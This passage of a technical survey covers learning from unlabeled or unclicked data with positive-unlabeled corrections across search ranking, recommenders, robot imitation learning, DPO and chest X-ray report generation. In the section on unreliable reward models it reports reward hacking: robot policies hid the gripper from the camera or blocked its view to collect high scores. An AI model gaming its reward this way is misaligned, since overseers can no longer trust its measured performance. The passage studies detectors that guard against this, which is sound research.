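Search engines have a similar problem, because users look at the top results more than the lower ones. In the standard model, the chance of a click is the chance that the user looks at that position times the chance that the document is relevant. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) used logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu to test corrections based on this model. They trained on clicks and compared the resulting rankings with experts' ratings of documents for 6,985 queries.

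The table gives the DCG for the top ten results. Some methods score one document at a time, and others compare all the results for a query.

| Loss and correction | Small model on fixed BERT features | BERT trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| One document, no correction | 7.55 | 7.25 |
| One document, two-tower model | 7.64 | 7.46 |
| One document, RegressionEM | 7.66 | – |
| One document, inverse propensities | 7.44 | 6.30 |
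| Whole list, no correction | 7.84 | 8.48 |
| Whole list, inverse propensities | 7.89 | 7.45 |
| Whole list, dual learning algorithm | 7.89 | 7.80 |

The corrections made little difference to the small models, and most of them hurt the BERT models. Training on the whole list instead of one document at a time helped more than any correction. BM25, an old formula based on matching words, scored 9.54 and beat every model trained on clicks, while a random order scored 6.69.

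The corrections consistently improved click prediction. Where they failed, the reason was not that relevance and position were impossible to tell apart. RegressionEM divides up missing clicks with the same formulas as ImplicitRM, but it lets the chance of being seen depend only on position. Its estimates agreed with those from three other methods, which compared clicks on the same document in different positions.

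Hager and colleagues suggest several other explanations. Experts and users may disagree about which documents are relevant. The experts rated documents from the top 1,000 candidates, whereas the logs contain only the top ten. Few of the test queries appear in the training data. Users may also have habits that the model ignores. The researchers stress that their results apply only to this dataset.

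A chatbot developer could have the same problem. Correcting for users' tendency to give likes may make a reward model better at predicting likes but no better at identifying accurate answers.

### A neutral class

Some researchers avoid having to call every missing item good or bad. In 2024, Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Unlocking the Hidden Treasures*, added a third class between the two. It differs from a neutral rating, because nobody has judged the items in it. Their method works as follows:

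1. Train with BPR until the model has learned something about each user's taste.
2. If a user has clicked n items, treat the n unclicked items with the lowest scores as negative.
3. Treat all the other unclicked items as neutral.
4. Average the numbers that represent the items in each class.
5. Train the model to score the positive average above the neutral one, and the neutral average above the negative one.

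In practice, the model makes this transition gradually and works with small batches of items. Two more loss terms spread the unclicked items apart and keep the classes from overlapping.

Because step 5 compares averages, a relevant item in the neutral class can keep a high score as long as the class average is lower. BPR would lower that item's score whenever it sampled the item as a negative. But step 2 relies on the model's own scores, so a good item that the model wrongly ranks last becomes a negative.

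Adding the neutral class to a factorization model trained with BPR improved the ranking measures by an average of 8.3% on film data and by 22.7% to 28.9% on three datasets of reviews and check-ins. The gains were usually smaller for stronger models, and one of these models did not improve overall on one dataset. Zhao and colleagues also deliberately mislabeled 10% of the known positives in two datasets as negatives. Their method was the most robust to this mislabeling of the four they compared, and the least robust was one that trains on many negatives.

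### Unclicked items as rejected answers

Developers now also build recommenders from language models. The prompt describes what the user has chosen, and the model writes the title of the next item. To train such a model with DPO, developers use the item the user chose as the preferred answer and some unclicked items as rejected answers. DPO then lowers the probability of items the user may never have seen.

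Since unclicked items are plentiful, several methods use many of them at once. *Mult-DPO* (2026) compares two of these, DMPO and S-DPO. With r_w as the implicit reward of the chosen item and r_l as that of a rejected one, their losses are

- DMPO: −log σ(r_w − average of r_l)
- S-DPO: −log [exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + Σ exp(r_l))]

*Mult-DPO* criticizes DMPO's average as ad hoc and prefers S-DPO, which follows from a standard model of how people rank several options. But S-DPO is riskier when some of the rejected items are good. DMPO pushes all rejected items down equally, while S-DPO pushes each one down in proportion to exp(r_l), so an item whose reward is two points higher than the others' is pushed down 7.4 times as hard. If its reward is high because the user would like it, S-DPO does the most damage to the best of the rejected items.

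*On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) argues for using even more unclicked items, because they help the model tell relevant items from irrelevant ones. It proposes sharing the unclicked items among the examples in a batch to save memory, and adjusting their influence during training.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE*, looked at which unclicked items to reject. Their recommender is not a language model, but it uses the DPO loss. On Amazon toy purchases, they measured how high the model ranked the user's next purchase, with a score of 1 for first place and 0 for anything outside the top five:

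| Rejected item | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (no DPO) | 0.0495 |
| Random unclicked item | 0.0491 |
| Unclicked item with the highest score | 0.0497 |
| Random choice from the 50 highest-scoring unclicked items | 0.0521 |

DPO hardly helped when the rejected answer was a random item, which is too easy, or the top-scoring item, which the user would often like. Choosing the rejected answer at random from the top 50 items raised the score by about 5%. A relevant item at the top of the list is then rejected about 2% of the time instead of every time. This spreads the wrong labels over more items but does not remove them. A pool of 10 items worked less well than a pool of 50.

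Huang and colleagues contrast recommendation with language models, where they say rejected responses are strictly incorrect. That is too optimistic, because a good response can also be rejected when it loses a comparison or when nobody rates it.

Another option is to look for good items among those without feedback. *Dual-Tree LLM-Enhanced Negative Sampling for Implicit Collaborative Filtering* (2026) uses a language model to identify unclicked items that the user would probably like, and adds them to the positives. According to the paper, this step accounts for most of the method's gains over other ways of choosing negatives.

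When several people have answered the same request, a developer can use their answers, rather than a model's guesses, to identify some of the good items. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) uses data in which several responders each suggested items for the same request. If training counts only one responder's suggestions as correct, the others' become false negatives. The researchers therefore sampled eight lists of recommendations from a language model, scored each against all the responders' suggestions, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the best list to the worst. The larger of two models scored 1.64 points higher with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning on the suggestions.

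But with the responders' combined suggestions as the preferred answer, the smaller model scored 1.71 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's explanation is that the model would rarely have written those lists itself.

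## Should a model's own outputs count as failures?

Some training methods count everything the policy produces as a failure. They take good examples from an expert or a stronger model and train a classifier, or the policy itself, to prefer those examples to the policy's own unrated outputs. These failure labels are mostly right while the policy is bad but become less accurate as it improves. Researchers first studied this problem in robotics.

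### Why an imitation classifier turns to the background

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which trains a policy from demonstrations without a hand-written reward. The policy attempts the task, and a classifier learns to tell its behavior from the expert's. The policy then trains to produce behavior that the classifier classifies as the expert's, and the cycle repeats. The classifier's training data is labeled 1 if it came from the expert and 0 if it came from the policy (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025).

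Let x now stand for a state, such as a camera image of the robot, and D(x) for the classifier's estimated probability that the state came from the expert. In the version Xu and Denil use, the classifier minimizes the yes/no loss and the policy receives the reward −log(1 − D(x)).

The zeros are naive negative labels, but in ideal conditions successes still earn a higher reward than failures. Suppose the expert always succeeds, the policy succeeds in a share π of its states, and successes look the same whoever achieves them. With equal amounts of data from both, the best classifier gives failures a probability of 0 of coming from the expert and successes a probability of 1/(1 + π). The probability for successes is 91% when the policy succeeds 10% of the time and 53% when it succeeds 90% of the time.

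But successes by the expert and the policy rarely look exactly the same. The lighting may differ, for example, and a classifier that uses the lighting can bring its loss to zero. The classifier gains more from such irrelevant features as the policy improves. The best classifier that judges only success has an average loss of 0.17 when π is 10% and 0.66 when π is 90%, so the benefit of using the lighting is almost four times as large at 90%.

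Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, call this tendency a critical vulnerability of the method. *SeMAIL* (2023) gives an extreme example, in which the expert and the policy controlled the same simulated cheetah in front of different video backgrounds. The classifier of an earlier imitation method gave the policy's behavior a probability near zero, so the policy received almost no useful reward. When the classifier received only task-relevant information, the probability was close to 0.5.

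### Treating the policy's attempts as unlabeled

Xu and Denil argue that a robot's goal is usually to complete the task, and that it doesn't need to be indistinguishable from the expert. They treat the demonstrations as labeled successes and the policy's states as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. The classifier's loss becomes the floored PU risk, with the demonstrations as the likes and the policy's states as the pool. The paper prints this loss twice, and the second version mistakenly swaps the two data sources in the subtraction.

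Counting mistakes shows why the floor matters. Suppose that half of the policy's states are successes, and compare a classifier that accepts all successes with one that accepts only images with the expert's lighting:

| | Naive error | PU risk | PU risk with floor at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all successes | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Accepts only the expert's lighting | 0% | −50% | 0% |

Without a floor, the PU risk favors classifying by lighting as strongly as naive labeling does, because it assumes that the demonstrations are a random sample of all successes. The floor produces a tie, which the training procedure breaks by reversing the gradient below the floor, as in Kiryo and colleagues' algorithm. This pushes the classifier to accept more of the policy's states, and it should end up accepting roughly a share π of them. Xu and Denil acknowledge that which states it accepts depends on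 the network's tendencies. The method works if the successes are the states the network most easily learns to accept.

They tested it on three simulated tasks, with classifiers that received only camera images. They compared it with a strong version of GAIL that randomly crops, flips and recolors the images to make memorization harder. The PU version used the same alterations.

| Task | Demonstrations | Prior | GAIL | PU version with floor |
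|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker: make a two-legged figure walk | 50 | 0.25 | Near expert | Near expert |
| Lifting: pick up a banana-shaped object | 50 | 0.5 | Slower and less successful | Near expert |
| Stacking: put a red block on a blue one | 200 | 0.7 | Overfitted from 10 million steps | Below expert, far ahead of GAIL |

On lifting, GAIL without the image alterations overfitted from the start and the policy did not learn.

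Xu and Denil also tested the classifiers on held-out demonstrations. GAIL's classifier kept recognizing its training demonstrations as successes but became less and less likely to recognize the held-out ones, so it had memorized the examples. The PU classifier recognized both. It also classified more of the policy's states as successes as the policy improved, ending with a share close to the prior of 0.5. This is only weak evidence that half of the states were successes, because the floor pushes the share toward the chosen prior.

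### Detecting where a reward model is unreliable

Xu and Denil used the same loss to protect a reward model from exploitation. When people or a simulator have scored only some states, the reward model can be badly wrong about the others, and training may lead the policy to exploit those errors. In a lifting task, a policy learned to move the gripper out of the camera's view, and the reward model then gave high scores even after the arm had dropped the object. In a stacking task, a policy blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

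The remedy is a second classifier that estimates whether the reward model is reliable in a given state. Its positive examples are the scored states, where developers can check the reward model's error, and its unlabeled examples are the states the policy visits. The policy gets the predicted reward if the classifier's output, D(x), is above 0.5, and zero otherwise.

In the lifting task, the reward model alone overestimated rewards. Adding a naive detector, which counts all the policy's states as unreliable, made it underestimate them, and the resulting policy was similarly poor. With the floored PU loss, the policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward. In the stacking task, the policy trained with the naive detector kept up at first, but then stopped improving and got worse. Taking the lowest score from several reward models did not solve the problem on the walker task, where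 the policy improved at first and then got worse.

When the irrelevant blocks had different shapes in the training data and the policy's environment, the classifiers had another easy way to tell the two apart. The PU versions again did better than the naive ones in both uses. But such a detector finds states similar to the scored ones, so it could also withhold reward from a new and better way of doing the task.

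### A fixed prior for an improving policy

On the lifting task, Xu and Denil varied the prior and tested the classifier on new demonstrations and known failures. The classifier labeled everything a failure when the prior was low and a success when it was high. With a prior of 0.5, it classified both groups correctly and trained the best policy. That value also worked best for the reliability detector.

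Xu and Denil chose the prior by trial and error, and found that the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations. They admit that keeping it fixed is not strictly correct, because the share of successes rises as the policy learns. If the prior is fixed at 0.5 and the true share is 0.1, the PU risk multiplies each state's probability of success by five, so every state with a probability above 20% gets the maximum score. When the true share reaches 0.9, the same prior multiplies the probabilities by 0.56. Xu and Denil suggest changing the prior on a schedule or estimating it during training, but did not test either.

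A developer who retrains a chatbot on its own outputs faces the same problem, because a prior estimated from an audit of last month's version may be too low for this month's.

### Learning from stored attempts

In offline training, the policy learns only from stored data. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) adapted the PU classifier to this setting. The method learns a reward from demonstrations and unlabeled attempts, uses it to score all the data, and trains the policy using those scores.

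They had 8,000 attempts at each of four manipulation tasks, of which about a quarter were successful. They used 161 to 298 successful attempts per task as demonstrations and discarded the remaining labels. These are the average returns on two of the tasks:

| Source of the reward | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every demonstration state, 0 for all others | 58 | 208 |
| Classifier with naive negative labels | 173 | 232 |
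| PU classifier | 214 | 257 |
| Classifier that ignores how attempts begin | 224 | 178 |
| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

The classifier in the fourth row uses the 2019 remedy for irrelevant features. This remedy penalizes the classifier if it can predict whether the expert was in control by looking at the first ten images of each attempt, before the robot has done anything meaningful. On Slide this worked slightly better than the PU loss, but on Stack banana it did worse than naive labels.

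Żołna and colleagues set the prior to 0.5 throughout, although only about a quarter of the attempts succeeded. The PU classifier still helped, which fits the earlier finding that overestimating the prior tends to do less harm than underestimating it.

### When zero rewards work

The poor results for flat zeros seem to conflict with a later finding. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept the true rewards on a small labeled dataset, gave every unlabeled step a reward of zero, the lowest possible, and trained on both sets. This often worked better than learning a reward model. In one check, about 60% of the unlabeled data came from successful attempts at the task, so most of the zeros were wrong.

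Let x be a state-action pair, r(x) its true reward and f(x) the share of the data on x that carries the true reward. If the rest of the data is given a reward of zero, the average reward in the combined data is f(x) · r(x), which has the same form as Elkan and Noto's equation for likes. If the labeled data are a random sample, f is constant and the zeros shrink all rewards by the same factor. The best policy then stays the same, except that any penalty for leaving the data counts for more relative to the rewards.

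If f varies, the zeros can favor the wrong actions. Yu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the learned policy's performance:

performance of the policy behind the data − reward bias − sampling error + improvement from training.

Giving unlabeled data a reward of zero can increase the reward bias, but the extra data reduces the sampling error. In the theoretical bound for a planning horizon of H steps, the sampling error grows with H² and the bias only with H. Zero rewards are therefore more likely to help in long tasks. Unlabeled data that shows good behavior can also help despite its wrong rewards, because offline methods keep the policy close to the behavior in the data.

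They tested these predictions on a simulated hopping robot, with 10,000 labeled steps and about a million unlabeled ones. Higher scores are better:

| Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Labeled data only | Unlabeled steps get zero | All steps get true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
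| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

The zeros helped most when the unlabeled data came from an expert, which is when the labels were most wrong. Adding zero-labeled data lowered the score in two cases. When random data was added to medium labeled data, the score fell from 28.7 to 9.9. True rewards would have raised it to 38.9, so the zeros caused the drop. The score also fell when expert data was combined with medium data, although the paper's text describes this as a case where zeros help. True rewards gave practically the same score there, so the added data, or the way the algorithm used them, must have caused the drop.

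Filtering reduced both losses. When Yu and colleagues kept only the unlabeled steps with high estimated value, the scores rose to 78.1 for expert and medium data and 33.2 for medium and random data.

The two studies' results are compatible because the studies use zero rewards differently. Yu and colleagues' labeled data contain true rewards, which distinguish successful steps from unsuccessful ones. In Żołna and colleagues' flat scheme, every demonstration state earns 1, even before the robot has moved, and an identical state in any other attempt earns 0. The reward depends on who was in control, so it carries little information about success. The studies also compared zeros with different alternatives. Yu and colleagues compared them with reward models trained on little labeled data, or with classifiers that used the unlabeled data as negatives, but not with a PU classifier. Neither study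 shows whether zeros or a PU classifier would perform better with the same data and training algorithm.

Much of the benefit of zero rewards may also be specific to multi-step tasks. In a simulated maze, adding unlabeled data with zero rewards raised the score from 17.2 to 82.7. A stored path through the maze shows where each move leads, and that information is correct even if the reward is wrong. A single chatbot answer provides much less information of this kind. If a developer gives a good answer a reward of zero, the policy mainly learns to write fewer answers like it.

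### Self-play with a language model

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) applies the idea behind GAIL to language models, with the language model itself as the classifier. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a dataset of prompts with good answers, on which the model has already trained. Each round works as follows:

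1. The current model, p_t, writes its own answer to each prompt.
2. A new model trains on the DPO loss, with the dataset's answer as preferred, the model's own answer as rejected and p_t as the reference model.
3. The new model replaces p_t.

No one checks whether the rejected answer is worse than the preferred one. Chen and colleagues prove that training still has a stopping point, which it reaches when the model produces each answer as often as it appears in the dataset. Every answer is then equally likely to be preferred or rejected, so no change to the model can make the average margin between the two positive. Leaving the model unchanged minimizes the loss, because the loss is convex and margins that vary around zero would raise it.

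Before that point, a perfectly trained model follows the rule

p_{t+1}(x) ∝ p_t(x) · [p_data(x)/p_t(x)]^(1/λ),

where x is again a response with its prompt, p_data describes the dataset and λ plays the role of β in DPO. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, one short and one long. The dataset gives the short one 60% of the time and the model gives it 20% of the time. With λ = 1, the model moves to 60% in one round, and with λ = 2 it moves to 38%. Either way, the long answer becomes less likely although nothing is wrong with it. If the dataset never contained the long answer, its probability would fall to zero.

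SPIN penalizes answers for being more common in the model's output than in the dataset, even when they are good. An answer better than anything in the dataset is always penalized, because the dataset doesn't contain it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed dataset limits how well the model can perform.

Real datasets make the problem worse, because they usually contain one answer per prompt and leave out many other good ones. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* warns of the same difficulty in robotics, where a policy that exactly matched a finite set of demonstrations would never visit a state missing from them. Both methods depend on the network to generalize from the examples instead of copying them.

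Using 50,000 prompts, SPIN raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral-7B from 58.14 to 63.16 on six standard tests. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and the gains continued to shrink after that. Further ordinary fine-tuning on the original answers added less than 1%. After two rounds, the SPIN model also outperformed a model trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4.

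Chen and colleagues describe the preferred answers as human, but they came from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models. The experiment therefore compared a small model's answers with a stronger model's, and most of the rejected answers were probably worse. In the paper's example, the small model invented exact percentages for how people in Southampton commute, while the preferred answer contained a disclaimer about lacking current data. After one round of training, the small model's answer no longer contained percentages.

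### Ranking the model's answers against an anchor

Rejecting a model's answers is riskier when they are nearly as good as the examples. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, let the model rank its own answers instead. A small model, the student, first learns to imitate a stronger teacher. For each new prompt, training then continues as follows:

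1. The teacher writes one answer, the anchor.
2. The student writes K answers of its own.
3. The student reads the anchor and gives each of its own answers a score, s_k. It scores the anchor in the same way, which gives s*.
4. Each answer gets a margin, r_k = s_k − s*, and a weight, σ(γr_k) · exp(r_k/τ), where γ and τ control how sharply the weight depends on the margin.
5. The weights, divided by their total, become target shares. Training moves the student's relative probabilities for the K answers toward these shares, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

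For example, suppose the anchor scores 1.00 and three student answers score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. With γ = 1 and τ = 1.2, the student answers' target shares are 42%, 39% and 19%. A good answer can gain probability even though the student wrote it. The weakest answer's share is still nearly a fifth.

Despite its name, the method uses only the framing of positive-unlabeled learning. It treats the anchor as a known positive and the student's answers as unlabeled. However, its loss has no class prior and does not subtract the positives' contribution from the loss on the pool. The target shares are soft pseudo-labels from the student.

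Kou and colleagues prove that the shares rank the answers in the same order as the scores, but this doesn't show that the scores reflect quality. They also prove that the average margin under the target shares is at most τ log K below the best one, where K is the number of answers. With three answers and the experiments' value of τ = 1.2, that limit is 1.32. If scores run from 0 to 1, as the paper's examples suggest, the gap can never exceed 1 anyway, so the limit adds no information.

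A large language model compared each student's answers with GPT-4o's, and the table gives the win rates for students from the Qwen2.5 family. SinglePair-DPO always ranks the teacher's answer above the student's, as in one round of SPIN. Self-PPO rewards the student's answers with its own scores, without an anchor. AnchorRank-DPO turns the anchor-based ranking into pairs for DPO, and LDL-GRPO is the method with target shares.

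| | Creative writing | Counting and probability | Geometry | Explaining images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.8% | 53.3% | 61.3% | 23.1% |
| SinglePair-DPO | 49.2% | 46.2% | 45.7% | 10.6% |
| Self-PPO | 54.3% | 51.8% | 63.8% | 24.1% |
| AnchorRank-DPO | 57.3% | 53.8% | 63.3% | 25.6% |
| LDL-GRPO | 58.8% | 57.8% | 72.4% | 26.1% |

Always rejecting the student's answer lowered the win rate on all four of these tasks, and on five of the six that Kou and colleagues tested with Qwen models. On writing and mathematics, the student already won at least half of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so many of the rejected answers were probably good. This may explain why the approach failed here but worked in SPIN, which used a weaker model.

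The anchor's contribution is harder to isolate because Self-PPO and AnchorRank-DPO also use different training algorithms. Self-PPO came within about three points of AnchorRank-DPO on all four tasks and slightly beat it on geometry. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that a weak student may judge its own answers poorly. A wrong anchor could make this worse, because the student might give its highest scores to answers that repeat the teacher's mistake.

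## How can preference optimization use responses that may be good?

Preference optimization trains the policy directly, so there is no reward model whose scores a developer could correct afterward. The simplest way to use unrated responses is to run DPO with each liked response as the preferred response and an unrated response to the same prompt as the rejected one. In the log of 10,000 responses, 57.4% of the unrated responses are good, so more than half of the pairs would contain two good responses.

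### The ceiling on held-out accuracy

A developer will usually hold out some of these pairs and check how often the model scores the liked response higher. Let h be the share of good responses among the unrated ones, and let A be the model's true accuracy, the chance that it scores a good response above a bad one. As with proxy AUC, the model has only an even chance on a pair of two good responses under random labeling, so

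accuracy on the pairs = h/2 + (1 − h) · A.

If 57.4% of the unrated responses are good, even a perfect model has a held-out accuracy of only 71.3%. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) derives this relationship and inverts it to recover true accuracy from measured accuracy. A held-out accuracy of 65% then corresponds to a true accuracy of 85%. For the same held-out accuracy, the true accuracy would be 80% if half of the unrated responses were good, and 93% if 65% were.

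Jain and colleagues also allow for likes on bad responses. If a share b of the liked responses is good, the accuracy on the pairs is ½ + (b − h)(A − ½). With b = 95%, the ceiling falls to 68.8%.

The pairs are worth keeping despite the low ceiling, as long as the labeling is random. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) shows that ranking marked positives above unlabeled examples is consistent with ranking positives above negatives.

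The ceiling can be lower for pairs that share a prompt, because likes come mostly from prompts that the policy handles well. Suppose 90% of the answers are good on half of the prompts and 30% on the other half. Three quarters of the likes then come from the easier prompts. If the developer samples a second answer to every prompt that has a liked one, 75% of the second answers are good, and the ceiling is 62.5%. The developer should therefore estimate h by having people rate a sample of the unrated responses in the pairs rather than a sample from the whole log.

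A score clearly above the ceiling means that the model has learned what gets liked, not just what is good. Suppose that half of the 10,000 responses are warm and half are plain, with 3,000 good and 2,000 bad ones of each kind. Users like a good warm response with probability 0.18 and a good plain one with probability 0.02. There are still 600 likes, and h is still 57.4%. Three models would score as follows:

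| What the model has learned | Liked above unrated | Good above bad |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 71.3% | 100% |
| Warmth only | 71.3% | 50% |
| Exact chance of a like | 84.0% | 100% |

The third model separates good responses from bad ones, but it also ranks every good warm response above every good plain one. The second model has learned nothing about quality and still reaches the ceiling, so a score at or below the ceiling does not prove that a model has learned quality. With 300 held-out pairs, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so only a score above roughly 76% would be clear evidence that it has.

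### Which good responses DPO pushes down

If the developer matches each of the 600 likes with a random unrated response, the expected numbers are these:

| | Times preferred | Times rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Good and warm | 540 | 157 |
| Good and plain | 60 | 188 |
| Bad | 0 | 255 |

If every good response had a propensity of 0.1, each kind of good response would be preferred 300 times and rejected 172 times, so training would favor both. With uneven labeling, good plain responses are rejected three times as often as they are preferred.

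The final result of training follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. Let s(x) be the chance that response x gets a like. If exactly one of two responses a and b has a like, the odds that it is a are

[s(a)/(1 − s(a))] / [s(b)/(1 − s(b))].

DPO models the log of these odds as the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. With enough data, a response's implicit reward therefore equals log[s(x)/(1 − s(x))] plus a constant. A reward model trained with naive negative labeling learns the same log-odds. Under random labeling, the implicit reward ranks responses correctly, but the reward gaps between good and excellent responses again nearly disappear.

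When good responses in one style are less likely to be labeled, DPO can nearly eliminate that style. The odds that a good warm response gets a like are 0.18/0.82, which is 10.8 times the odds for a good plain one. If the policy wrote equal numbers of both before training, DPO with β = 1 cuts the plain ones from 50% of its good responses to 8.5%. DPO users often set β to about 0.1, which raises the factor of 10.8 to the tenth power and leaves almost no good plain responses.

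Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that rejected responses dominate DPO's loss, so DPO often fails to make preferred responses more likely. One reason is that the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Halving the probability of the rejected response therefore lowers the loss as much as doubling that of the preferred one, and a probability can always be halved. They propose a version of DPO that limits the influence of rejected responses. This should limit the damage when a rejected response is good, but it does not identify which rejected responses are good.

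Recommender developers face the same problem with unclicked items. *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* favors using many of them as negatives but warns that adding them carelessly brings in false negatives and can lower performance. Huang and colleagues keep the ordinary loss for predicting the next item and add the DPO loss to it, so training still directly raises the score of the item the user chose.

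### PU-DPO for X-ray reports

Kobayashi and colleagues built a correction for one-sided errors into DPO. Their models write reports on chest X-rays and learn from hospital reports, which often leave out findings that are visible in the image. If training treats an unreported finding as absent, the model learns to leave it out too.

PU-DPO judges individual findings rather than whole reports. For each image and each finding, the developer prepares two versions of a report that differ only in whether they mention the finding. The version that mentions it should be preferred if the finding is present, and the other version if it is absent. The developer knows which version to prefer when the hospital report mentions the finding, but not when the report does not mention it.

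Let z be the implicit reward of the version with the finding minus that of the version without it, and let π be the share of images in which the finding is present. The PU risk then becomes

R = π · E_present[−log σ(z)] + E_all[−log σ(−z)] − π · E_present[−log σ(−z)].

Images whose reports mention the finding supply the estimates of both E_present terms, which assumes that reports omit the finding at random. In practice, Kobayashi and colleagues put a floor of zero under the difference between the last two terms. Without the floor, the loss simplifies, because −log σ(z) + log σ(−z) = −z:

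R = E_all[−log σ(−z)] − π · E_present[z].

Every image pushes the model toward omitting the finding, but less strongly as the model's confidence in the omission grows. Reported cases also push it toward including the finding, with a strength that doesn't depend on that confidence. This constant push compensates for cases where the finding is present but unreported, which wrongly push the model toward omitting it.

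Kobayashi and colleagues illustrate this with a batch of 64 images, 32 of which have reports that mention the finding. With π = 0.6, about 6.4 of the other images also show it. The model gives the version with the finding a 90% chance of being preferred when the finding is present and a 20% chance when it is absent. With correct labels, the images that show the finding would push the model toward mentioning it with a strength of 0.06. Under PU-DPO, the reported cases push toward mentioning it with 0.15 and the unreported ones push against it with 0.09, which leaves the same 0.06. By their formula for naive DPO, the reported cases push toward it with 0.10 and the unreported ones push against it with 0.18, so training on the batch pushes the model to omit a finding that is present.

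Training data for PU-DPO comes from edited reports:

1. The model writes a report on the image.
2. A language model, GPT-OSS 120B, corrects its treatment of the finding to match the hospital report.
3. The same language model produces one version that mentions the finding and one that does not discuss it at all.
4. A filter removes pairs in which either version differs in length from the original by more than half.

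A radiologist checked 70 pairs, rated 69 of them, and judged 67 usable. The preferred version was clinically correct in only 14 of the 20 pairs where the hospital report mentioned the finding. In the notes, the radiologist attributed this to hospital reports that sounded too certain, not to the editing.

### How often do reports leave findings out?

The case for PU-DPO depends on how often real reports omit findings. Kobayashi and colleagues drew 332 X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset from Stanford, and asked radiologists to rate each finding on a five-point scale from definitely absent to definitely present. They kept the ratings of the two radiologists who had completed more than five X-rays. In this review, the hospital reports had omitted 14 of 32 cases of enlarged heart (cardiomegaly).

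A finding counted as present if either radiologist called it probably or definitely present. This rule is generous, so some of the 14 "omissions" may be cases where the original radiologist looked and disagreed. But a separate set of 500 CheXpert images, labeled by majority vote of five radiologists, suggests that reports do omit findings. Cardiomegaly was present in 151 of these images, and the original reports did not mention it in 102 of those cases.

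### Tests with deleted findings

The first test of PU-DPO used images with confirmed labels, half with the finding and half without. Kobayashi and colleagues deleted the finding from 10%, 20% or 30% of the positive reports at random. They then trained MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and text, in three ways. The first was naive DPO, which treats every missing finding as absent. The second was Dr-DPO, a version of DPO designed to tolerate wrong preference labels. The third was PU-DPO with the correct prior of 0.5. The table shows sensitivity, the share of present findings that the model's reports mentioned, on 5,000 test images per finding:

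| Finding and share deleted | Naive DPO | Dr-DPO | PU-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, 0% | 75% | 76% | 76% |
| Fluid around the lungs, 10% | 73% | 74% | 77% |
| Fluid around the lungs, 20% | 69% | 68% | 76% |
| Fluid around the lungs, 30% | 73% | 63% | 76% |
| Cardiomegaly, 0% | 77% | 77% | 80% |
| Cardiomegaly, 10% | 79% | 77% | 79% |
| Cardiomegaly, 20% | 75% | 75% | 81% |
| Cardiomegaly, 30% | 68% | 69% | 78% |

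PU-DPO kept its sensitivity while the other two lost some. The paper describes a steady decline for naive DPO, but naive DPO's sensitivity for fluid recovered from 69% to 73% between the last two deletion levels. PU-DPO's advantage for cardiomegaly came with lower specificity, the share of absent findings that the reports correctly did not mention. With 30% deleted, its specificity was 87%, compared with 91% for both alternatives.

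Training on contrasting pairs reduced error more than the PU correction did. Kobayashi and colleagues also tested a PU-corrected version of ordinary fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the preferred report without lowering that of the other report. With 30% of the mentions deleted, the average squared error in the model's probabilities that fluid was present was 0.238 for the original model, 0.232 for corrected fine-tuning, 0.182 for naive DPO and 0.173 for PU-DPO.

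These conditions are also much milder than those in a chatbot log. With 30% of the mentions deleted, 23% of the images without a mention still show the finding, and 70% of the positives are correctly labeled. In the log of 10,000 responses, 57.4% of the unlabeled responses are good, and only 10% of the good responses are labeled.

### Why corrections for random flips do not fit

Most methods for noisy preferences assume symmetric errors, in which an annotator sometimes picks the wrong response and is equally likely to do so whichever response is better. A standard correction assumes that each label flips with probability ε, which must be below 50%. If responses like x get a positive label with probability p, the correction takes their true chance of being positive to be

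(p − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

If half of the images show the finding and 30% of their mentions are deleted, 15% of all labels are wrong. An image that clearly shows the finding then has a mention 70% of the time, and the symmetric correction with ε = 15% gives it a 79% chance of showing the finding. An image that clearly does not show the finding never has a mention, and the correction gives it an impossible −21%. The correction treats some mentions as errors, although all of them are right, and allows for too few errors among the omissions. Dividing by the 70% propensity instead gives the correct values of 100% and 0%.

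The problem is worse for likes. The symmetric formula gives a result above 50% only if p is above 50%, so it always agrees with the majority label. A response that is certain to be good gets a like 10% of the time in the log, so the formula counts it as probably bad for any ε.

Pairing a liked response with an unrated one introduces a different kind of error. If every liked response is good, many of these pairs are ties that the data records as wins for the liked response. None of the pairs is in the wrong order, so reversing some of them would not help.

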